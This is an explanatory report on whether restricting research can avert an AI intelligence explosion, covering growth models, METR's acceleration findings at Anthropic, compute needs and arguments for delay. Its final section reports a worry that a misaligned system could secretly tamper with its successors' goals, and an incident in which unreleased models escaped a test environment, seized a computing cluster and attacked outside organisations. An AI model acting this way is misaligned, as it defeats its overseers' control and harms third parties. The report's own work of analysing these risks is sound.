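# Can a sudden intelligence explosion be avoided by restricting the research that could trigger it?

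## What is a sudden intelligence explosion, and what would it mean to restrict its trigger?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the mid-20th century. It has become a practical question now that AI companies hand much of their research to AI systems. Doing so is already speeding up the work at one company, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion in nearly the same way. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading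 AI companies.

The loop behind the explosion is called recursive self-improvement. An AI system helps build a better successor, which then does the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more strictly, only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. This report uses the broader sense because a loop that still includes people can also accelerate. Likewise, automated AI research means research and development that AI systems carry out, with or without human direction.

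The trigger of such a loop is the experiment, training run or expansion of automated AI research after which progress begins to accelerate by itself. A restriction is any rule that bans, caps, slows or sets conditions on work that could be a trigger. Proposals vary greatly in strength. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development can continue without catastrophic risk. Chan and colleagues make a weaker proposal, that governments develop ways to pace automated research, such as a limit on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. The AI company Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development,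 according to Scientific American.

### Good's argument

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. In 1960 IBM asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple visual patterns, and it left him thinking that such networks were as likely a road to machine intelligence as ordinary programming. A few years later came the paper that gave the intelligence explosion its name. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs as follows:

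1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is then the last invention that people need to make.

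The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. A machine that beats every human designer can improve on what humans would have built, but it doesn't follow that it can improve on itself at the same rate, or for long. The next improvement might be as hard for the machine as the first one was for us. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly the designers improve compared with how quickly the problems get harder. The argument contains no estimate of either rate, and no timescale. Good did think that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

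The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out two passages that people who quote Good usually leave out. In the first, which opens the paper, Good wrote that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In the second, he wrote that the machine would be the "last invention" only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and he wrote that people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition.

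### Hard and soft takeoff

In a talk to the Accelerating Change conference forty years after Good's paper, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (2005) addressed the timescale that Good had left out. He called the arrival of intellect beyond the human level the "technological singularity" and asked how long the transition would last. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might disagree about when it began or ended. A hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. Vinge found many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, but he compared a hard one to an avalanche or an earthquake, an event quite possibly beyond any rational planning.

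The term "intelligence explosion" now has a broader meaning. Five years of progress in eight months would qualify, though that is about sixty times slower than Vinge's 100 hours. A legislature or inspector can do little in 100 hours, so a restriction would have to prevent the explosion from starting. Over eight months, if someone was watching, a government could still notice the explosion and order a stop.

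Vinge gave one line each to three ways a hard takeoff might begin: as the side effect of "some random, innocent experiment", as a marketing coup (perhaps an inadvertent one), or as the chaotic climax of a military arms race. Each would be led by different people. The innocent experimenter would not know that a ban on dangerous research applied to the work. A company launching a product would at least be visible, but its customers and rivals would press it to hurry. Armed forces in a race would know what they were building and have strong reasons to hide it.

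### How AI research is done today

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on data and change these numbers slightly to improve the results. Most AI research tries to improve this process through better data, network designs and training methods, and through code that gets more out of the same chips.

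The search begins with ideas, most of them modest. Anthropic describes progress as mostly incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Discoveries as big as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. To find out whether an idea works, researchers try it on small models, where a failure wastes little computing, and then on larger ones to see whether the gain holds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, notes that experiments done to prepare for a big model are often called "derisking runs". Researchers choose the experiments and interpret the results, while engineers write the code and keep the machines running. Often the same people do both jobs, and AI systems increasingly do part of each.

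A company commits to a large training run only after this, and the run can take three months or more. It accounts for the smaller part of spending, though outsiders tend to picture it as the whole of AI development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu 2026, Epoch AI) compares three companies' total spending on research compute, meaning the hardware and operations used to train, run and test AI systems, with the part spent on the final runs of released models. At OpenAI in 2024, the final runs took about $500 million out of $5 billion, or 9.6%. At two much smaller Chinese companies, the shares were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure dollars rather than calculations. The final runs'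 share of calculations is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

The company then starts using the finished model internally, often well before the public hears of it. METR found that the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This stage is decisive for an intelligence explosion because the model produced by one round of research helps carry out the next. A company can also start using a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips need years of manufacturing and construction.

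A restriction could apply at any of these points. Rules about ideas would have to govern what people may study or publish. Small experiments are cheap and numerous, and a dangerous one may look much like a harmless one. The large run is the easiest to restrict because it occupies a great many chips for a long time, but a cap on final runs alone would not cover the activities that accounted for between 77% and 90% of research compute spending at the three companies. Rules could also cover internal use. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators might examine a system before its developer deploys it internally. A rule that applied only at public release would come too late, because by then the model could already have helped to build its successor.

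### Three meanings of "trigger"

Whether restricting research can prevent an intelligence explosion depends on what would trigger one, and people who argue about this have had at least three different triggers in mind.

One possible trigger is a single small experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagined a "seed AI", a program that can produce an improved version of itself, which then does the same. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) likens the seed AI's role to that of a catalyst in a powder keg. Vinge's innocent experiment is a similar case. If an explosion can start this way, restricting research is unlikely to prevent one. The work doesn't need a large data centre, the person doing it may not realise what it could trigger, and a ban would have to succeed everywhere, every time. A ban could usefully reduce the number of attempts,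 but it could not guarantee prevention.

The trigger could instead be a very large training run. On this view, the explosion starts only when someone uses enough compute to produce a model that does AI research about as well as human experts, and copies of it take over the research. A restriction has its best chance of working if this is the trigger, because few organisations can pay for such a run and a rule can set a limit before anyone reaches it. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose includes limits on the scale of training. But a limit that is safe one year could be too high the next, because experiments below it can yield methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Denain and Wu also point out that a competitor who learns what worked for the leaders could repeat their results at a fraction of the original cost.

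The current practice of AI companies fits neither picture very well. Each month they give AI systems a larger part of the research, with more compute and less supervision, and no single day stands out as the start. Chan and colleagues therefore treat "scale-ups of automated AI R&D" as the thing to pace, and they concede that an intelligence explosion is still hard to define precisely. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, uses a gradual criterion. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses its threshold when it observes or expects two things: that overall capabilities are advancing at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation by AI, rather than faster growth in compute, plausibly accounts for the difference. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may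 imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who read the policy alongside METR's report from the same week, thought that it already had.

That disagreement is typical of the problems with a gradual trigger. Restriction is feasible in principle, since the companies are known and their automated research runs in large data centres, but it has to be a speed limit. Someone must set the limit, and someone outside the company must be able to measure the speed. Each increment also benefits the company, and no single increment stands out as the dangerous one.

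### The window of vulnerability

Most of these proposals aim at delay. The case for delay depends on whether it becomes possible to build a trigger before there are reliable ways to keep the resulting systems safe, so that they do what people intend and people can still correct or stop them. If it does, the time in between is the window of vulnerability, and a restriction is meant to keep anyone from setting off the explosion during that window. If the safety methods come first, this reason for restriction no longer applies.

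There is no agreed date for when the window will open or close. Salvaggio doubts that it is about to open, because today's models have improved most on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and he sees no reason to infer that they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close. When the window will close is even less clear. Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to explain how to control it. If he was right, the window cannot close until after the trigger, so a restriction that prevented the trigger would also keep the window from ever closing. Scher and colleagues assume instead that people can learn to develop such systems safely while the dangerous work is halted. Their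 halt ends when a condition is met, and nobody can say how many years that would take.

Vinge wanted to avoid a hard takeoff, but he did not rely on restricting research to prevent one. In the 2005 talk he said there were very good arguments that banning forms of research is "an exercise in futility". He did not give those arguments there, but in 1993 he had argued that competition between rivals would make bans futile. He favored intelligence amplification, which means strengthening human minds through better computer interfaces or through biology. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many of whom had never thought about the singularity. Amplification might let people keep up as a runaway approached, and with the internet it might allow a very large number of thoughtful people to work on the problem. Vinge admitted that this might not slow the transition at all. He also took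 seriously an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, that human brains carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" and that machines designed from scratch could be less destructive than amplified people. His answer was to spread the benefits widely and encourage public research, since nobody could ban secret military research.

Amplification has proved hard to separate from the AI development it was meant to keep under control. Much of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic came from human researchers who remained in charge and used AI models as assistants. This is close to what Vinge recommended, but the same assistants also help build the next model.

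## How could automated AI research run away, and how large a trigger would it need?

Good's argument left open whether recursive self-improvement would speed up or fade. Better AI systems add to the research effort, but researchers find the easy improvements first. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Economists who study innovation use a standard equation to weigh these two effects against each other. It shows when the loop would run away and how much a restriction would have to hold back.

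### The growth model

Let S stand for the quality of AI software. A simple way to picture S is as the number of copies of a model, at a given level of ability, that a fixed stock of chips can run. Let R stand for research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The model is then:

growth rate of S = k × R^a × S^(−b)

The growth rate, or pace of progress, is the percentage by which S rises in a given time, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the researchers doubles the pace if a is 1, but raises it by only 68% if a is 0.75, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the pace by 29% unless more researchers join. The ratio r = a/b is called the "returns to research effort", and most of the debate about an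 intelligence explosion concerns its value.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed set of chips. An improvement that lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers doubles both R and S. Replacing R with S in the equation makes the pace of progress proportional to S^(a−b). If r is above 1, a is larger than b, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows, and if r is exactly 1, it continues at a steady pace.

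Suppose that R stays fixed, perhaps because a law limits how much research AI systems may do. The pace then changes as S^(−b), so it falls with every improvement. If a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, then r = 1.5. After a 16-fold gain in S, the pace in the first case has doubled, since 16^0.25 is 2. With R fixed, it has dropped to a quarter, since 16^(−0.5) is 1/4. Both cases have the same software, difficulty of ideas and value of r.

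Research labour could also grow, but more slowly than S. If R grows as S raised to some power, the pace rises only when that power is greater than 1/r. A partial cap is therefore enough in the model if it keeps R growing more slowly than S^(1/r). The table gives results for the same values of a and b. The times assume a starting pace that would double S every 4.5 months, an estimate of recent software progress that Chan and colleagues use.

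| Growth in research labour while S rises 16-fold | Pace at the end, compared with the start | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (in step with S) | 2 times | 13 months |
| 6.3-fold (as S^(1/r)) | unchanged | 18 months |
| 4-fold | 0.71 times | 22 months |
| none | 0.25 times | 39 months |

These figures come from the model, not from observation. If the model is right, a cap would slow progress. The software still improves 16-fold in the bottom row, but it takes three times as long as in the top row, and the pace falls rather than rises.

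R also rises by itself as software improves, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. A rule that froze the number of chips available for automated research would therefore leave the loop in the top row. To stay in the second row, a company would have to keep cutting those chips, by about 60% in total over the 16-fold gain.

The table also leaves out the jump in R that full automation might bring at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that AI models produce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model working on a day-long research task produced about 500,000. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that a system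 as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

Even a much smaller jump would make a large difference in the model. If R rose 100-fold overnight, the pace would rise about 32-fold. If a government then froze R at the new level, the pace would start to fall, but it would not return to its original level until S had risen 1,000-fold. That rise would take about 13 months, compared with nearly four years at the original pace. Such a speed-up can happen even when r is below 1, and a rule that only limits further growth in R after the jump would come too late to prevent it.

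The model makes strong assumptions. It treats software quality as a single number, though researchers do not agree on how to weigh cheaper AI models against more capable ones. It assumes that AI systems can replace people at every task, that R rises in proportion to S, and that a and b stay constant. It also assumes that experiments never run short of chips and that a company can use each improvement as soon as someone finds it. In the top row of the table, S becomes infinite after about 26 months, which is physically impossible. Economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the table.

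### How large is r?

The values of r in the recent debate come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which uses historical data on progress in three subfields of AI research and on the number of people publishing in each. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean a runaway after full automation. But the 90% intervals that Chan and colleagues give in a note are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, so the data for those subfields are also compatible with a loop that fades.

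Averaging the central estimates gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of S takes about 76% as long as the one before. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after about nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, when five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today. The 17 months begin at full automation, which has not happened yet, and the calculation requires r to stay above 1 throughout.

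The value of a is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, though Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort as a reason to expect less than double. The ratio r could be about right anyway, because an error that inflates a may inflate b too. But the timing would change, because it depends on the difference between a and b. If a is 0.75 and r stays the same, the same calculation shows the pace increasing tenfold in about two and a half years instead of one and a half.

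Other errors could make the estimates of r itself too high or too low. Counting authors is a crude way to measure research labour because the count depends on where one draws the border of a subfield. The estimates also measure progress by how much compute it takes to train a model, whereas the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how much compute it takes to run one. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, and including these would raise r. AI companies were also adding chips very quickly during the same years, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to better ideas may have come from larger computers, or from ideas that work only on large computers. If so, r would be lower in a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips, which is the case that matters for a sudden explosion.

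Uncertainty about r makes it hard to know where to set any cap. For a 16-fold gain in S, research labour could grow up to tenfold without acceleration if r is 1.2, but only 4.3-fold if r is 1.9, and 2.4-fold if r is 3.21, the highest value in any of the three intervals. A regulator who did not know r would have to choose between a strict cap that might be unnecessary and a loose one that might fail.

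Some obstacles do not appear in r. Suppose that people still have to do a tenth of the work and that AI systems finish the rest instantly. If the steps have to follow one another, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, however many AI researchers join. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson and colleagues, 2026) models this problem for software and hardware together. According to Chan and colleagues, it finds that an explosion is possible in principle if automation takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. No good data exist on which tasks will be hard to automate, or for how long.

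Long training runs set another limit. If each new model takes three months to train, there can be at most four generations a year, even if the research in between takes no time. Companies can partly avoid this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding ways to shorten the run. Training data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. That shortage would affect AI research less than most subjects, because an AI system can change some code, run it and measure the result, while a system that designs medicines has to wait for laboratory tests. An explosion could therefore be well under way in AI research before other sciences sped up much.

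### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from one company, Anthropic. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. It studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used for them, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

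METR measured the pace with an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR's report, as quoted in The Indian Express, the company made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year".

The choice of method affects the estimate as much as statistical noise does. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate was a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. A year brings about 17 months of progress at 1.4 times the old pace, and about 23 months at 1.9 times. Neither is an intelligence explosion yet,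 since five years of progress in eight months would need 7.5 times the old pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But Anthropic's compute could still have grown at its usual rate, so METR did not show that progress would have doubled on a fixed stock of chips. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI.

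New methods can also accelerate progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced its first such model in September 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period. Their arrival alone therefore does not easily explain a further doubling after October 2025, but another invention with as large an effect could look much the same on a graph.

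METR cautioned that its index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's earlier progress might also have looked slower than it was, making the recent rise look steeper, according to the journalists Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But the estimate would understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further gains over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR had no confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work.

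Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing passages include the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern is serious, and it will come up again wherever governments or rivals want proof of a company's pace, because the information they need to verify a speed limit could also help them exceed it.

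METR's visit somewhat changed the public picture. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it said it was plausible that the total did exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "about two" would have been a fairer description. thezvi argues that the public models alone could be read as one large step followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

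Measures of individual productivity give much larger numbers. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who had the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had spent little effort on them and one person's speed is not the company's speed. Under the growth model, if research labour had risen 12-fold and a were 0.75, the pace should have risen more than sixfold. Delay may explain some of the shortfall, since the newest model had barely had time to affect its successors. The rest must come from exaggerated answers or from obstacles that faster coding doesn't remove, such as waiting for chips.

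Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argued that if each line was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents at least doubled a researcher's effective output. Colleagues at METR disagreed, and only Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, had checked the mathematics. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. Participants put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR doubted that the gains were this large, partly because it expected people to overstate the gain in value if they judged it by speed.

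### Is the loop strong enough to run away?

A doubling while people still direct the research does not show whether the loop can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) draws the line at "self-sustaining acceleration", which AI systems reach when they can accelerate progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues regard this as a necessary condition for an explosion through software alone, and they cite the paper for the judgment that automation has not yet gone far enough. The acceleration at Anthropic has not been shown to meet this standard, because METR did not test what would happen if the outside inputs stopped growing.

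The technologist Ramez Naam puts the threshold much further away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argued that the feedback from AI into AI research is five to ten times too weak to produce a runaway. Closing that gap would take between two and three and a half doublings in the strength of the feedback. Naam wrote in September 2026, before METR published its figures for Anthropic's unreleased models. Those figures weaken any argument that progress has not sped up at all, but they don't refute his, because a feedback loop can double the pace of research and still die out if the outside inputs stop growing.

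Tests of whole research projects also support the doubters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, then asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. An earlier automated system did write a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though Chan and colleagues caution that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

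Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic's newest internal models came later. But the result fits METR's finding, as McCandlish summarised it, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Current systems seem to supply a lot of the engineering and much less of the judgment about which questions to pursue. In the model's terms, R has grown a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others, so the remaining human tasks hold back the total.

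AI systems are nevertheless taking over more of the work. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. In a February risk report, the company had argued that its models at that time posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that it did not adequately support that claim.

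*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI systems to progress from assistants to autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

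The participants were also split over regulatory "red lines", which the interviewers defined as limits that should bring a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Some participants thought that certain remedies could be worse than the problem. Almost all supported measures to make the companies' work more transparent, which seems natural given that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves. A participant can believe that the risk is serious and still doubt that anyone could specify in advance when a gradual process becomes dangerous.

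These numbers are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Only 25 of the 182 researchers whom Field and colleagues invited took part, and people who worry about the subject were probably more willing to talk. Ten of the 25 came through personal connections and recommendations. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured, which at least some informed observers underestimated. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. thezvi thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on a few months of data and assumes that none of the obstacles above will matter more as automation proceeds.

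### How much compute would the trigger need?

All the evidence from Anthropic concerns a company with enormous computing resources. A restriction would be far harder to maintain if a few people in an ordinary office could set off the same process. Writers on AI have debated this possibility since long before language models existed.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it at length on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours. He argued that human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have a broadly similar design, yet they gave people overwhelming power over other animals. A modest improvement in design might therefore bring an enormous gain in ability. His seed AI could also rewrite its own program, which humans had never been able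 to do with their brains. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, where a chain reaction dies away if each fission causes slightly less than one other on average, and grows explosively if it causes slightly more than one. The growth model has the same kind of threshold at r = 1.

Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one small team could do it alone. Past leaps in growth, such as the spread of farming and industry, had come from many innovations that people copied, sold and built on. He expected useful intelligence to consist largely of accumulated knowledge and many modest improvements rather than a single powerful insight. A team that found one improvement would still depend on everyone else for the others, and its own discovery would soon leak.

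AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected. The leading systems learned from a vast amount of human writing and improved through many small changes and a huge increase in computing power. But the gains have been concentrated in a handful of companies, which fits less well with his picture of innovation spread across a whole economy. Yudkowsky's scenario of a small project remains possible if a different method of building AI would work far better than the present one.

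Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made that case in 2025 in two posts titled *Foom & Doom*. He thinks the brain learns through a fairly simple set of algorithms that nobody has yet worked out. In his view, a program built on those algorithms, rather than a language model like today's, could go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people with very little further research or compute. His main evidence is the human brain, which needs far less data and power than a large AI model. People invented all of science and technology with brains of the same basic design.

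The brain shows that a compact general learner is physically possible, but it is little evidence of how hard the algorithms would be to find, or how many experiments people would need first. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to build animal brains, and each person still needs many years of learning to become an expert. We can't use the growth model to judge Byrnes's prediction either, because the model assumes that S rises smoothly while ideas get steadily harder to find, and Byrnes predicts a jump that breaks that pattern.

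For the present kind of AI, there is better evidence on how much computing power new ideas require. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 36 innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power their inventors had used. By his estimates, about half of the innovations took less than the power of eight Nvidia H100 chips, which fit into a single server. A strict cap on hardware would have left those inventors free to work. Among the innovations that used significant resources, Barnett found that the computing power required doubled every year.

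Barnett's count weights all innovations equally, but some matter far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested important innovations on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold, for a total of under 100-fold. Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale. The switch from an older type of network to the Transformer made the greatest difference, and the Transformer's advantage grew with compute.

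These findings are consistent because an idea can take little computing to discover but a lot to exploit. For example, Vaswani and colleagues (2017) trained the Transformer models in *Attention Is All You Need* on one machine with eight Nvidia chips much weaker than H100s. Turning the idea into today's language models took much larger computers. A small group could make a crucial discovery of this kind, but someone with far more computing would probably have to exploit it. Restricting only large computers would not stop the discovery, and exploiting it later might take fewer chips as methods improved.

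A group also has to run its AI researchers, which may take little hardware. By Chan and colleagues' figures, 1,000 AI researchers would produce 500 million tokens a day, or one twenty-thousandth of what OpenAI can generate. The calculation again assumes that an expert-level system needs no more hardware to run than present ones, and that the group already has such a system. Building one from scratch currently takes a very large training run. A stolen or openly published model would remove that barrier, leaving the group only the problem of testing its ideas.

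Experiments may be the bottleneck for large companies as well as small groups. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it can, a million AI researchers could get around the shortage by choosing their experiments more carefully, but otherwise most of them would be waiting for chips to run experiments on.

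Whether labour can replace compute in AI research depends on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu found that labour could replace compute fairly easily when they considered total research compute. But when they accounted for the growing size of the models that companies want to improve, they found that research needs both, so the scarcer one limits its pace. In that case, an explosion through software alone is not possible. Better algorithms don't remove this limit by themselves. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a better model with the same chips, and the experiments then have to keep up with that model.

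The data cover only four companies and cannot show which version is right. Researchers can already predict some properties of a large model from very small ones, and AI systems might learn to do it better. But some ideas, like the Transformer, show most of their value only at scale, so researchers would tend to miss them in small tests. Chan and colleagues consider the question open and ask companies for more data on how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

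If experiments have to grow with the leading models, triggering an explosion would take the resources of a frontier company, and even those may not be enough without a steady supply of new chips. If small experiments are sufficient, a company could accelerate on the hardware it already has, and a smaller group with a copy of a capable model might follow. The evidence so far suggests that the first explosion would need a large trigger, because nobody has yet built an expert-level AI researcher on a small budget and the only measured acceleration comes from a company with vast amounts of compute. But all of that evidence concerns today's kind of neural network. If Byrnes is right that a far more efficient method exists, limiting large data centres would not prevent the experiment that discovers it.

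## Why might delaying the trigger make catastrophe less likely?

Delaying the trigger makes sense only if a later explosion would be safer, and by enough to justify the wait. The argument has four premises:

1. An explosion that starts before reliable safety methods exist is more likely to end in catastrophe than one that starts afterwards.
2. Safety methods improve with time.
3. A restriction delays the explosion and so provides that time.
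4. The harm that the restriction does is smaller than the risk it removes.

Catastrophe here means that AI systems kill most or all people, or permanently take control away from them. In his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, defends all four premises with reservations. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would delay AI development for at least several years as AI approached superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Most of his doubts are about what real governments could manage.

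The argument applies an older principle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, differential technological development. People can rarely stop a technology for good, but they can influence the order in which technologies arrive, so they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the protective ones. By this principle, speeding up safety research is as useful as slowing the trigger, provided that safety comes first. The principle can also count against delay. Bostrom pointed out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangerous inventions, while those inventions would do little to make superintelligence safe, which is a reason to want superintelligence first.

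### Why an early explosion would be worse

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson argued that the acceleration would come at the worst possible time. It would begin when AI systems could do all the research at an AI company. He expected that, at about the same time, these systems would gain extremely dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, and people would lose the ability to understand and supervise their work. He thought software progress might then run ten times as fast as before, so that one year would bring a jump almost as large as the one from GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent paragraphs, to GPT-4. He also worried that a system with the wrong goals could secretly tamper with the development of its successors to give them the wrong goals too.

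Companies already have trouble controlling their models at the present pace. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, describe an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their closed test environment. The models took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Engineers can usually investigate such an incident before the next generation of models arrives, but during an intelligence explosion, several generations might arrive before they had finished.

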